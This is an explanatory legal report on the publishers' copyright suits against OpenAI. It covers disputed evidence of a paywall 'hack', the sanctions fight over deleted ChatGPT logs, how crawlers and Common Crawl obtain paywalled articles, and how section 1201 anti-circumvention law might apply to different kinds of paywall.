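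Whether OpenAI used a hack to collect articles is therefore a question of fact, but Stein would decide whether a hack counts against fair use, and how heavily. If the case reached trial, he could ask jurors specific questions about what OpenAI did and then apply the four factors to their answers himself.

This division makes it hard to win without a trial by relying on an ambiguous message. On the publishers' motion, Stein has to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, so he would have to accept that an employee might have used the hack to read one more article. On OpenAI's motion, he has to give the publishers the benefit of any inference a reasonable jury could draw. Signs in the sealed record that employees used the hack on a large scale could be enough to send the question to trial. If the record contains only "ah nice", Stein could decide that a jury would be speculating.

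The judge could also avoid the factual dispute. If he concludes that how OpenAI obtained an article doesn't affect fair use, he can assume the worst about the hack and still rule for OpenAI. Or he could accept OpenAI's denial and rule for the publishers because of market harm. A trial over the paywall is likely only if he thinks the method of access could change the result and the evidence supports more than one answer.

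### The fight over deleted chat logs

Other evidence may be missing. In a motion filed on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its training data and ChatGPT logs, and of deleting logs it had a duty to keep. The plaintiffs seek no sanctions against Microsoft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

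In September 2024, OpenAI told Wang that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. The publishers' experts then had to search the data themselves on OpenAI's laptops in a controlled room in San Francisco. In May 2025, OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco swore that the company had no mechanism to search a large set of chat logs for specific content. OpenAI later chose Monaco to testify on its behalf, so his answers count as the company's. Wang found him poorly prepared and ordered a second deposition.

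At that April 2026 deposition, Monaco described an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The publishers say its staff had built tools to search training data and chat logs for signs of regurgitation, and that by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, the staff had collected 78 million conversations with personal details removed. Much of the testimony is redacted in the public motion, so this description comes largely from OpenAI's opponents.

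The publishers complain separately about deleted chat logs. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers say the company took no steps to comply and destroyed billions of conversations over the course of the suit.

The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the replacements at 10 percent of the sample, though their itemized figures add up to closer to 9 percent. They say the changes left too few conversations that involved grounding. The sample OpenAI first delivered contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable".

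OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company called the disputed conduct routine. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that a spokesperson accused the outlets of invading users' privacy. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

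Privacy is a plausible reason for not wanting to keep chats that users had deleted, but it poorly explains telling a court that a search tool did not exist. OpenAI argued to Wang earlier in 2026 that Giraffe's analysis addressed a question closely related to, but different from, the one the publishers were asking. Whether that distinction is fair or a technicality depends partly on testimony that remains sealed. Wang has found that OpenAI obstructed Monaco's first deposition, but she has not found that it deleted logs to hide them.

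After receiving the motion, Wang told the parties to propose a briefing schedule by July 17, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling had been reported by the start of December.

The publishers want an order that does several things:

| Request | Effect if granted |
|---|---|
| Bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations | OpenAI loses its main statistic on how rare regurgitation is |
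| Find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" grounding and regurgitation | The publishers no longer have to prove either point from the logs |
| Forbid OpenAI to argue otherwise, and instruct the jury | Jurors must accept the finding |
| Award lawyers' and experts' fees | OpenAI pays for the discovery fight |

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. PayAuthors reports that figure from OpenAI's October brief, where the company also says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates.

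An adverse inference is a presumption that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. A court can draw one about lost electronic data under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. The publishers need only show that this intent was more likely than not. They also rely on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a court order and does not require that kind of intent.

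Even winning this motion completely would do little to clarify the paywall exchange, because chat logs don't show how OpenAI gathered its training articles. A finding of systematic grounding would be relevant to Browse, but it would not prove that any of the pages were behind a paywall.

### The withdrawn study of AI-written books

The study removed from the record in October 2026 was about books, and it was removed only in the authors' cases. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) identifies it as "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", by the authors' expert Tuhin Chakrabarty. In a one-paragraph order on October 6, Stein barred the authors from relying on it and struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski.

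The authors had announced four days earlier that they would stop using the paper, so Stein granted the motion without opposition. He did not decide whether their lawyers had paid for the paper, which the authors' side and the paper's writers denied under oath. OpenAI presents the funding as a fact on its page about the Times lawsuit, and does not mention the denials or that the order concerned a different group of plaintiffs.

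The paper was meant to support the market dilution theory, which holds that a large volume of AI-written text harms the market for originals even when it copies no passage. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes what appears to be the same research. Between January 2023 and March 2026, the cumulative catalog of books in the study grew 38-fold while quarterly sales grew 7-fold. Revenue per book fell in most genres. Books with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but only 12 percent of unit sales, and they took some of the top sales ranks from books with no AI text.

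The gap between 38 and 7 is less dramatic than it looks because a cumulative catalog counts every book released so far, while quarterly sales cover only three months. The lost sales ranks are more direct evidence that AI-written books compete with human authors.

The order leaves the authors free to argue dilution with other evidence. It does not weaken the newspapers' case, because their market argument depends on whether people read a chatbot's answer instead of an article, and a study of book sales could not have settled that.

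## How paywalled articles reach a model

Some websites send the full text of a paywalled article to every visitor and rely on the visitor's browser to hide it, so a crawler can receive the article without hacking anything. Other websites withhold the text from visitors who don't have access. Both systems count as paywalls, so a claim that OpenAI got past a paywall could mean anything from downloading an ordinary web page to defeating a login.

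### How websites limit access

A website that relies on the browser to enforce its paywall sends the full article and a script, a small program that checks whether the reader subscribes and covers or removes the text if they don't. People on slow connections sometimes see the article for a second before it disappears. Many crawlers download a page's code but don't run its scripts, since running them across billions of pages would be slow and expensive. These crawlers receive the full article, and the script that would hide it never runs.

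A metered paywall counts the articles each reader opens and requires payment once the free allowance runs out. The website usually keeps the count in the reader's browser or account. Crawlers often have no account and keep no record of earlier visits, so each request can look like a new reader's first article. In its draft complaint, The New York Times says it generally lets registered users read a limited number of articles before they have to subscribe. It tolerates some unpaid reading because the traffic brings in advertising revenue and future subscribers.

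On the strictest websites, the server sends the full article only after the reader logs in. Anyone else, human or crawler, receives a headline and perhaps a paragraph or two, and the rest isn't hidden anywhere in the page. A crawler without a subscriber's login would normally have to find the article somewhere else.

Publishers mix these methods and make exceptions, most of all for search engines. A search for a name that appears in an article's twelfth paragraph will find the article only if the search engine has indexed that paragraph, so publishers often send search crawlers more text than they send anonymous readers. Google asks publishers to label the paywalled text in the page's code so that it can distinguish this practice from an attempt to deceive searchers. The Times describes the arrangement as an exchange in which it lets search engines index its articles and expects them to send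 readers back. It says it never gave anyone permission to use the articles for generative AI.

Some paywall exceptions are temporary. In an August 2025 thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, *Questions on News Common Crawl data* (2025), the archive's director, Rich Skrenta, wrote that publishers often leave articles outside the paywall at first to attract crawlers and search traffic, then move them behind it. A crawler that visited before the move would have copied the text from an open page, even if readers now have to pay for the article.

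### OpenAI's own scraping

To train GPT-2, announced in 2019, OpenAI built WebText, a dataset of web pages from 45 million links that Reddit users had posted. The Times's website was the fifth-largest source, with 333,160 entries, according to the Times's complaint. An expanded version, WebText2, was used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. An open-source re-creation of WebText2 includes 209,707 Times addresses, or 1.23 percent of its sources. WebText2 made up less than 4 percent of the text available for training GPT-3 but 22 percent of the training mix, so it was weighted more than five times as heavily as its size alone would imply.

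OpenAI collected the pages for these datasets itself instead of taking them from someone else's archive. If anyone used the hack that a colleague mentioned to Brockman to gather training data, they most likely used it here. But the scale of the scraping doesn't prove that anyone did. A person with ten free articles a month would need almost 2,800 years to open 333,160 articles, so the Times's website can't have counted the scraper as one reader and stopped it at the limit. The site may have treated each request as a new visitor, or sent the full text and relied on the browser to hide it. It may also have sent only the opening paragraphs of many articles.

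In its answer to the section 1202 claim, OpenAI explains that its extraction scripts kept only the blocks of human language in a page's raw code. An article that a paywall script would have hidden in a browser is still in that code as human language, so the extraction scripts would have kept it even if nobody at OpenAI had thought about paywalls.

OpenAI may have passed paywalls this way, deliberately or without noticing. The company denies bypassing them and says on its page about the case that it trains on "publicly available data". It is unclear whether that phrase covers articles that a server sends to every visitor but that the publisher meant only subscribers to read.

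OpenAI later introduced a training crawler called GPTBot, which websites can block by name. By the end of 2023, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research that PPC Land cites. Those blocks did not affect articles that OpenAI had already collected.

### Common Crawl

Starting with GPT-3, OpenAI also used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages gathered by the project's own crawler. The Times counts at least 16 million unique records of its content in the archive. That is more than two and a half times the number of articles it is suing over, partly because the count includes recipes, Wirecutter product reviews and sports coverage from The Athletic.

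Many of the news articles in Common Crawl's archive are paywalled. Alex Reisner investigated the archive for The Atlantic in November 2025, and Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes his explanation. Reisner found that Common Crawl doesn't log in to websites, but it never runs the code that checks for a subscription, so it gets the full text from sites that rely on that code. He estimates that the archive contains millions of articles from news organizations, including the Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Economist.

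Common Crawl denies the accusation, saying that it does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade access restrictions, and that it honors robots.txt. Both accounts can be accurate, because a crawler that ignores all scripts isn't designed to evade paywalls but will still collect articles from any site whose paywall is a script. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes the crawler as circumventing paywall mechanisms, which assumes that not running a script counts as circumvention. Under section 1201, that depends on what the statute counts as an access control.

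OpenAI downloaded its copy from Common Crawl, an archive that has no paywall, so if anyone got past the Times's paywall on this route, it was Common Crawl. OpenAI was still subject to the publishers' conditions, because Common Crawl's terms require users to observe the terms of the websites it scrapes, according to PPC Land. In the mailing-list thread, a Common Crawl representative who signed as Greg recommended using none of the archive's Times data. That advice came years after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so it doesn't show what the company knew at the time.

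Publishers had trouble checking what the archive held. According to Reisner, a search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 through 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls included Times articles. A lawyer who ran that search would have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to object to.

### Licensed and second-hand copies

OpenAI obtained the *New York Times* Annotated Corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, so it did not have to pass a paywall. The corpus's 1.8 million articles run from 1987 to June 2007, almost four years before the Times introduced its metered paywall. The license allows non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

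Paywalled articles can also reach a model through other websites. Newspapers license articles to one another, and a story behind a paywall on one site can be free on a partner's. The Daily News group says in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that even its licensees may not scrape its websites and must collect articles through specified channels. Subscribers also copy articles, and if one pastes a column into a public forum, a crawler can collect it there without encountering a paywall.

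OpenAI has relied on such copies in its defense, saying in a February 2024 motion quoted by Law360 that virtually all the material in the Times's examples of copied output "already appear[s] on multiple public websites". That would explain how a model learned a famous article without anyone going through the Times's paywall. It answers the infringement claim less well, since copying an article from someone else's unauthorized copy is still copying it. OpenAI was also describing only the examples in one exhibit, which the Times had picked, not millions of ordinary news stories.

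Second-hand copies could also have gotten past OpenAI's blocklist of publishers' domains. A domain blocklist filters by web address, so it would remove an article on nytimes.com but leave the same article on a blog.

### Fetching text for an answer

Grounding starts from search results. Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, collects pages for Bing's index, and publishers generally allow it because they want readers to find them. When ChatGPT sends Bing a query, Bing can return a snippet of a paywalled article without OpenAI contacting the publisher. No one has bypassed the paywall at this stage. The dispute is over using content that the publisher let Microsoft collect for search to ground ChatGPT's answers.

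OpenAI's figure of more than 96 percent refers to alleged Browse copies that were search results and never led to a page request. Most results of any search go unopened, which helps explain the high percentage. If a search returned 25 results and led to one page request, the figure would be 96 percent. The percentage also doesn't show how many pages were requested. If the publishers allege a million copies, the remainder could be as many as 40,000 page requests.

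When Browse opens a page, it identifies itself as ChatGPT-User, and what it receives depends on the website. Some servers send only the opening paragraphs to people who haven't logged in, while others send the whole article and rely on the browser to hide it. In the second case, OpenAI's software controls how the text is used. In July 2023 OpenAI suspended Browse for almost three months, saying that a user who asked for the full text of a page might get it. If a live request did return paywalled text, OpenAI's software got past the paywall in response to a user's question.

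A website can refuse these requests in robots.txt or set its server to reject them, which OpenAI calls a hard block. OpenAI disclosed the ChatGPT-User name in March 2023. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, according to PPC Land, but the Times waited nearly a year to block ChatGPT-User and added a hard block in April 2024. Most live requests to the Times under that name therefore came within a period of about one year.

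A chatbot can reproduce paywalled articles that the publisher knowingly let a crawler collect. The Times's complaint includes long passages that Microsoft's Bing Chat reproduced from two Times articles, one about Hamas's attack on Israel and one about swimming pools in Paris. Both appeared in the fall of 2023, after the April cutoff for the training data of OpenAI's latest model at the time, so the chatbot must have retrieved the text instead of reproducing it from training data. The Times says the text came from copies that Microsoft had made for its search index. If so, Microsoft didn't need to get past the paywall to collect the articles, but it gave readers text that the Times charges for.

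The publishers also allege a larger transfer. According to PayAuthors, the October version of their brief accuses Microsoft of selling OpenAI a copy of the Bing index and running a secret crawler for OpenAI. If the index copy included full articles, OpenAI could have received paywalled text in bulk because publishers had given a search engine access, and it would have had little need to hack the paywalls. The alleged crawler would be harder to defend, since publishers can't block a crawler they don't know about. No court has ruled on either accusation.

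Outside developers built some of the tools named in the publishers' brief. OpenAI lets people publish customized versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, and the brief lists ones called Bypass Paywall, Remove Paywall, NYTimesGPT and News Summarizer Ace. Another, Article Reader, offers to summarize a paywalled article from its address. The names sound incriminating, but they don't prove that the tools worked. A GPT called Bypass Paywall might summarize only the paragraphs that any visitor can read. When such a tool does work, the developer designed the bypass, the user asked for it and OpenAI's platform ran it. Contributory infringement is the claim that best fits this conduct, but it is no longer in the case.

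A chatbot can also get a reader past a paywall without visiting a website. In one example from the Times's complaint, a user said they were "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", a 2012 feature about an avalanche, and ChatGPT supplied its opening paragraphs. The Times attributes the text to the model's training, but the example doesn't show where OpenAI got its copy of the article.

### Matching articles to the data

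Before testing for a close match, the Times and the Daily News group remove quoted material and every character that isn't a letter. This presumably prevents false matches based on widely reported statements, such as a mayor's, and keeps differences in punctuation from hiding real matches. The remaining text must pass both parts of the test, the 80 percent share of three-word sequences and the unbroken run of 16 words.

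Suppose an article consists of one sentence: "The city council voted late on Tuesday to close the old ferry terminal and sell the land to a developer from Albany." It has 22 words and therefore 20 three-word sequences, starting with "the city council" and "city council voted". To count as a copy, a text must contain at least 16 of them.

| Text in the defendants' data | Sequences found | Longest shared run | Match? |
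|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence with "builder" in place of "developer" | 17 of 20 (85%) | 19 words | Yes |
| The sentence with "disused" in place of "old" | 17 of 20 (85%) | 11 words | No |
| The first 16 words only | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 words | No |
| "On Tuesday night the council agreed to shut the old ferry terminal and find a buyer for its land" | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5 words | No |

The second version fails only because the example is so short. In an 800-word article, changing one word in the middle would still leave plenty of runs longer than 16 words. The last version fails because it reports the same facts in different words, which copyright allows.

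If the paywall let a crawler collect only the opening of an article, that copy would fail the 80 percent test, so a match shows that the defendants had most of the article's text. If the Times's server was withholding the full article from non-subscribers when the copy was made, whoever made it must have got the rest another way, though not necessarily by hacking.

Ziff Davis uses a different test, which compares single words. A copy counts as exact if it contains 95 percent of the article's words. It counts as a revised version if it contains 80 percent and the two texts have a Jaccard similarity above 50 percent, meaning that more than half of the distinct words across both texts appear in each. The Jaccard condition screens out long documents that match only because they contain so many words. For example, a report with 2,500 different words might include 190 of an article's 200, or 95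 percent, but their Jaccard similarity would be below 8 percent. PPC Land mentions the Jaccard condition only for revised versions. The test as described also ignores word order, so it gives weaker proof of copying than a shared run of 16 words.

### The number nobody has published

According to OpenAI's brief, as reported by PPC Land, the News plaintiffs' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of the 10.8 million asserted works in training. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million. There is no public count of how many of the 6.3 million were obtained by bypassing a paywall.

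The number must be well below 6.3 million. The Intercept's articles are free to read, and the Daily News group says its papers use paywalls for only "some of their content". About 4 million of the Times's works date from before 1981. The Times's online archive offers some old articles in full and others only in part, so a crawler would often have collected too little text to pass the matching test. That may account for some of the 4.5 million works with no alleged use.

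Getting a count would be much harder than setting an upper limit. For each article, an expert would need to know which page the copy came from, when someone fetched it and what the website was sending to non-subscribers that day. Matching the text doesn't show any of this. Common Crawl stores each page's address, the date and the code that the server sent, so an expert could look for full articles that arrived with a paywall script attached. But that would be evidence of what Common Crawl did. For pages that OpenAI fetched itself, the evidence would have to come from OpenAI's scraping code, its logs and any addresses it kept with the text.

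The publishers accuse OpenAI of concealing better search tools. Those tools would find copies of articles faster, but they wouldn't show how a copy was obtained unless someone had saved a record of it.

Many articles probably entered the training data more than once. A Times story from 2005 could have come from the Annotated Corpus, Common Crawl, a link on Reddit and a blog that reprinted it. If the publishers proved that OpenAI took one of those copies from behind the paywall, OpenAI could reply that it would have had the story anyway. That reply is strongest for articles in the Annotated Corpus and weakest for recent investigations that the Times showed only to subscribers and search engines.

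More of the record may become public. On September 29, 2026, Bloomberg Industry Group, which publishes Bloomberg Law, asked to intervene in the case to unseal the redacted parts of the Times's draft complaint and its exhibits. The publishers do not object, but Microsoft does, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026).

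## Whether getting past a paywall breaks anti-circumvention law

Reading a paywalled article without paying violates section 1201 only if the statute protects that kind of paywall and the reader does something to defeat it. The statute probably protects a login that the newspaper's server enforces, but probably not a script that hides the article after the server has sent it. These are predictions, because the recent AI rulings on section 1201 concern robots.txt, YouTube and search results rather than newspaper paywalls.

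### What the statute bans

Section 1201(a)(1)(A), which Congress passed in 1998, bans circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Such a measure has to be something like software or hardware, so a ban on scraping in the Times's terms of service doesn't count.

Under the statute, a measure "effectively" controls access if, in ordinary operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. This definition concerns how the measure works rather than how strong it is. A password counts as information, and the decryption inside a licensed DVD player counts as a process. Courts have treated DVD encryption as an access control even though free software can defeat it.

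Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure. The person must also lack the copyright owner's authority, so an engineer the Times hires to attack its paywall doesn't break the law.

Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, explains that section 1201 prohibits trafficking in tools that defeat either access controls or copy controls, but prohibits the act of circumvention only for access controls. If a newspaper lets everyone read an article but disables copy and paste, a reader who gets around that restriction doesn't violate the statute.

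### Stein's robots.txt rulings

Ziff Davis sued OpenAI under section 1201 even though it rarely uses paywalls. It argued that its robots.txt files were an access control and that GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, had circumvented them by scraping its websites anyway. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025, writing that the files control access no more than a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" controls access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore the files and fetch the page without supplying a password or completing any other process.

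Stein also held that ignoring a request isn't circumvention. Circumvention requires an action that "disables or voids" the measure, comparable to decrypting a work or breaking into a computer system. The lawyer Barry Sookman calls the decision the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation (*Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025).

Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, in which a court treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein distinguished that case because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, blocked users from viewing pages that a robots.txt file excluded. Whether a robots.txt file counts as an access control can therefore depend on whether software enforces it.

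Ziff Davis asked to amend its claim with stronger allegations that OpenAI's employees had found that obeying robots.txt hindered their work, and that the company had "affirmatively reconfigured its bot" to bypass the files. Stein refused on December 18, in a second *Opinion & Order* (2025), because the amended claim would still fail. Even on Ziff Davis's account, robots.txt stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to have it read and obey the file. Since the files were not an access control, Stein didn't decide whether reconfiguring the crawler was circumvention.

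That reasoning limits how much the message about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall" could help a section 1201 claim. Intent doesn't determine whether the paywall was an access control, even if the word "hack" may suggest that someone meant to defeat it.

### Bot detection and YouTube

Plaintiffs have had more success when a website actively tries to keep software out. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells scraping tools, and Perplexity, an AI search company, over snippets of Reddit posts in Google's search results. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which uses small tests to tell people from bots. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit alleges that SerpApi gets past SearchGuard with proxy servers and false browser identities.

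The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't control access to text that any person could read. Judge Paul Engelmayer, who sits in the same federal district as Stein, disagreed and let most of the section 1201 claims proceed. He compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens a house's door for residents but not visitors. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported the ruling on July 31.

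Less than two weeks earlier, another judge had dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). Google doesn't own the copyright in most of what its search results display, and it alleged only in general terms that it held licenses. But Reddit described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google. A newspaper would usually have less trouble showing that the copyright owner authorized the paywall, because it puts up its own paywall around articles it owns.

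Record companies have brought similar claims against Suno and Udio, two makers of AI music generators, for downloading songs from YouTube. Anyone can play the songs for free, but YouTube encrypts the address of each file with what the record companies call a "rolling cipher". They say that Suno and Udio used tools that get past the cipher. In April 2026, Hellerstein let the claim against Udio continue. In August, Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, let record companies add a similar claim against Suno.

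Both judges had to assume the allegations were true, and neither decided that the cipher is an access control. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* lists another early ruling for a plaintiff, *Cordova v. Huneault*, from January 2026. The main objection to these rulings is that they let a website use section 1201 to restrict material it shows to everyone. Kieran McCarthy, who writes about scraping law, argues in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"* (2026) that the DMCA is displacing copyright law for public content.

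The Second Circuit may settle part of this dispute. When Hellerstein ruled, an appeal by Yout, a service for saving YouTube videos, was pending there. Yout argues that YouTube has no access controls because anyone can watch its videos. Hellerstein said the appeal raised questions relevant to his own case. The Second Circuit's decision would bind Stein.

### How each kind of paywall would fare

Some principles Saylor drew from older cases also apply to paywalls. A measure can control access even if it lets many people in, but not if another way to the work is readily available. Saylor quoted *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer cartridge case in which the appeals court reasoned that a lock on the back door of a house doesn't control access if the front door has no lock.

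A paywall that depends on a script in the reader's browser has the same weakness as robots.txt, because it affects only visitors whose software acts on it. A crawler has the text before the script runs. Publishers could answer that browsers normally run scripts, so in the ordinary course a reader without a subscription doesn't see the article. That is a better argument than Ziff Davis had, but the text has already reached the reader's computer, even if it doesn't appear on the screen.

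Metered paywalls are harder to classify. A new visitor can read an article without supplying anything, which suggests that access is uncontrolled. But a meter does block some readers, and Engelmayer accepted that a measure can control access even if it admits some visitors. The case could depend on how someone gets past the meter. Suppose a server allows each internet address ten articles a month. A programmer who spreads requests for 10,000 articles over 1,000 addresses has deliberately defeated the limit, much as Reddit accuses SerpApi of doing with proxies. If the website instead keeps its count in the browser and a crawler never stores it, that would be harder to call circumvention.

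A login that the server enforces is the best candidate for an access control, because the server withholds the article until it receives a valid password. An outsider who exploits a bug to extract the article has bypassed the login on almost any reading of the statute. The newspaper could still lose if it left the same article open elsewhere. In *Digital Drilling Data Systems v. Petrolink Services* (2020), the owner of a drilling database required a physical key to use its own software, but anyone with access to the computer could open the database with an ordinary open-source program. The Fifth Circuit held that the key did not control access. A newspaper that requires a login for an article but sends the full text to anyone who opens its print-friendly page may have the same problem.

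Websites can also refuse requests from particular crawlers, as the Times did with ChatGPT-User, Browse's crawler. Stein's lawn comparison doesn't fit this kind of block, because the block works whether or not the crawler's maker cooperates. If OpenAI had fetched the articles anyway under another name, the publishers would have a stronger circumvention claim than Ziff Davis had over robots.txt.

| How someone gets the article | Would it be circumvention? | Closest ruling |
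|---|---|---|
| Downloads the full text without running the script that hides it | Probably not | Stein on robots.txt |
| Uses many internet addresses to beat a server's meter | Possibly | *Reddit v. SerpApi* |
| Pretends to be Google's crawler | Unclear | *Reddit v. SerpApi* and *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* point in different directions |
| Logs in with a subscriber's password | Probably not in New York | *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* |
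| Exploits a bug to get past a login | Almost certainly | The DVD encryption cases |

Engelmayer let the direct circumvention claim against Perplexity proceed partly because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the search queries itself. If OpenAI only downloaded articles that Common Crawl had already collected, it played no comparable part in gathering them.

### Real passwords and false names

In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), Berkshire used someone else's password to get into I.M.S.'s website. A judge in the same district as Stein held that this was not circumvention. Berkshire had used the login as designed, so it had bypassed "permission to engage and move through the technological measure", not the measure itself.

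OpenAI would not have violated section 1201 under *I.M.S.* if it had bought one subscription and used the password to scrape the Times's whole archive, though the Times could still claim that it broke the subscription agreement. However, in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), a federal judge in California declined to follow *I.M.S.* and allowed a claim based on the unauthorized use of passwords. Neither decision binds Stein, but Saylor relied on *I.M.S.* in August 2026.

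Pretending to be a search engine falls between these cases. Many publishers send search engines fuller text, which a program can get by changing one line in its request to claim to be Google's crawler. OpenAI could compare that line to the password in *I.M.S.*, since the website's own system accepted it. The publishers could reply that a false name is forged, unlike the password, which I.M.S. had issued, and that Engelmayer counted false browser identities among the signs of circumvention. A publisher's argument would be stronger if its server checked that the request came from Google's addresses and the scraper fooled that check.

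The "hack" in the message to Brockman could be any of these methods. Without knowing which one the colleague meant, nobody can say whether using it would have been illegal under section 1201.

### Fair use and the link to infringement

Fair use excuses copying, but the Second Circuit has refused to treat it as a right to bypass an access control. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that decrypted DVDs. He argued that the ban on such programs kept people from making fair use of films. The court upheld the ban, reasoning that fair use doesn't guarantee access by the copier's preferred method. A critic could still film a scene from a television screen, just as a scholar can pay for a newspaper article and quote it. Hudson Institute's *EFF Dealt Another Blow in Attempt to Strike Down Section 1201* cites the ruling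 against a later challenge by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

The separation also helps defendants. Section 1201(c)(1) preserves defenses to infringement, "including fair use". In *Corley*, the Second Circuit read that provision to mean that the DMCA doesn't prohibit the fair use of information merely because someone obtained it in a way the DMCA makes illegal. A court could therefore find that OpenAI circumvented a paywall and still rule that training on the articles was fair use. It could also reject the fair use defense without deciding whether anyone circumvented a paywall. A separate question is whether a judge may count improper access against a defendant in the fair use analysis.

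Both plaintiffs and defendants rely on this separation. In *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025), the labels argue that it does not matter why a defendant got past an access control, and that this reading does not eliminate fair use. In defending against a circumvention claim, Apple (2026) asked a court to strike the plaintiffs' requests for relief based on infringement because their complaint was about access.

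Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement to violate section 1201. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Skylink sold a universal remote control that could open Chamberlain's garage doors by getting past a security code in the opener's software. Homeowners who used the remote weren't infringing anyone's copyright. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink and held that section 1201 prohibits only access reasonably related to the rights copyright protects.

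The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically and evaded the game's detection system. It held that section 1201(a) gives copyright owners a separate right against circumvention, even where no infringement follows. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, note that plaintiffs use anti-circumvention claims against scrapers when infringement is hard to allege.

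The disagreement could matter a great deal in a training case. Suppose OpenAI got past a login to collect articles, and a court then found that training on them was fair use. Under *Chamberlain*, OpenAI could argue that it didn't break anti-circumvention law because the access led to no infringement, but that argument would fail under *MDY*. Engelmayer declined to choose between the two approaches because he found that Reddit had alleged a sufficient connection under either one.

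### The claim the Times did not bring

OpenAI does face a section 1201 claim in another case. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in a California federal court in August, accuses the company of circumventing YouTube's access restrictions. The Times has no such claim in its case, so Stein doesn't need to decide whether the newspaper's paywall is an access control, and the publishers can't cite a finding by the court that OpenAI violated section 1201.

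The Times could ask to add the claim, but the filing deadline is a problem. The Copyright Act, which includes section 1201, requires a plaintiff to sue within three years after a claim accrues. OpenAI had scraped the articles for GPT-2 by 2019. In the Second Circuit, the period for an infringement claim starts when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have, and a court would probably treat circumvention the same way. If the Times learned about the hack only from OpenAI's internal documents, it could argue that the period began when it received them. OpenAI could answer that the Times should have suspected circumvention by the time it sued, on December 27, 2023, so the period would end no later than December 27, 2026.

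The Times might avoid that deadline by amending its existing complaint. Under Rule 15(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a new claim counts as filed on the date of the original complaint if it arises from the same conduct. But Stein would first have to allow the amendment, and in August 2026 he refused new contributory infringement allegations for lack of good cause.

The record companies suing Suno could add a circumvention claim more easily. They learned in May 2025, from Suno's answers to written questions, that it had downloaded audio from YouTube, and Saylor let them add the claim the following year under a rule that courts should give such permission freely. The Times would also need more facts than reporters have quoted, because a complaint has to describe a plausible act of circumvention and the exchange with Brockman mentions only a possible method.

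### The suit against Brave

The Times has used section 1201 against another company. On November 2, 2026, it sued Brave Software, which makes the Brave browser and search engine, in federal court in Manhattan. Three papers in the Daily News group, including the Chicago Tribune, filed a nearly identical suit the same day. Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, reports that both complaints include a circumvention claim over the browser's paywall blocker, as well as three copyright infringement claims and one for unjust enrichment.

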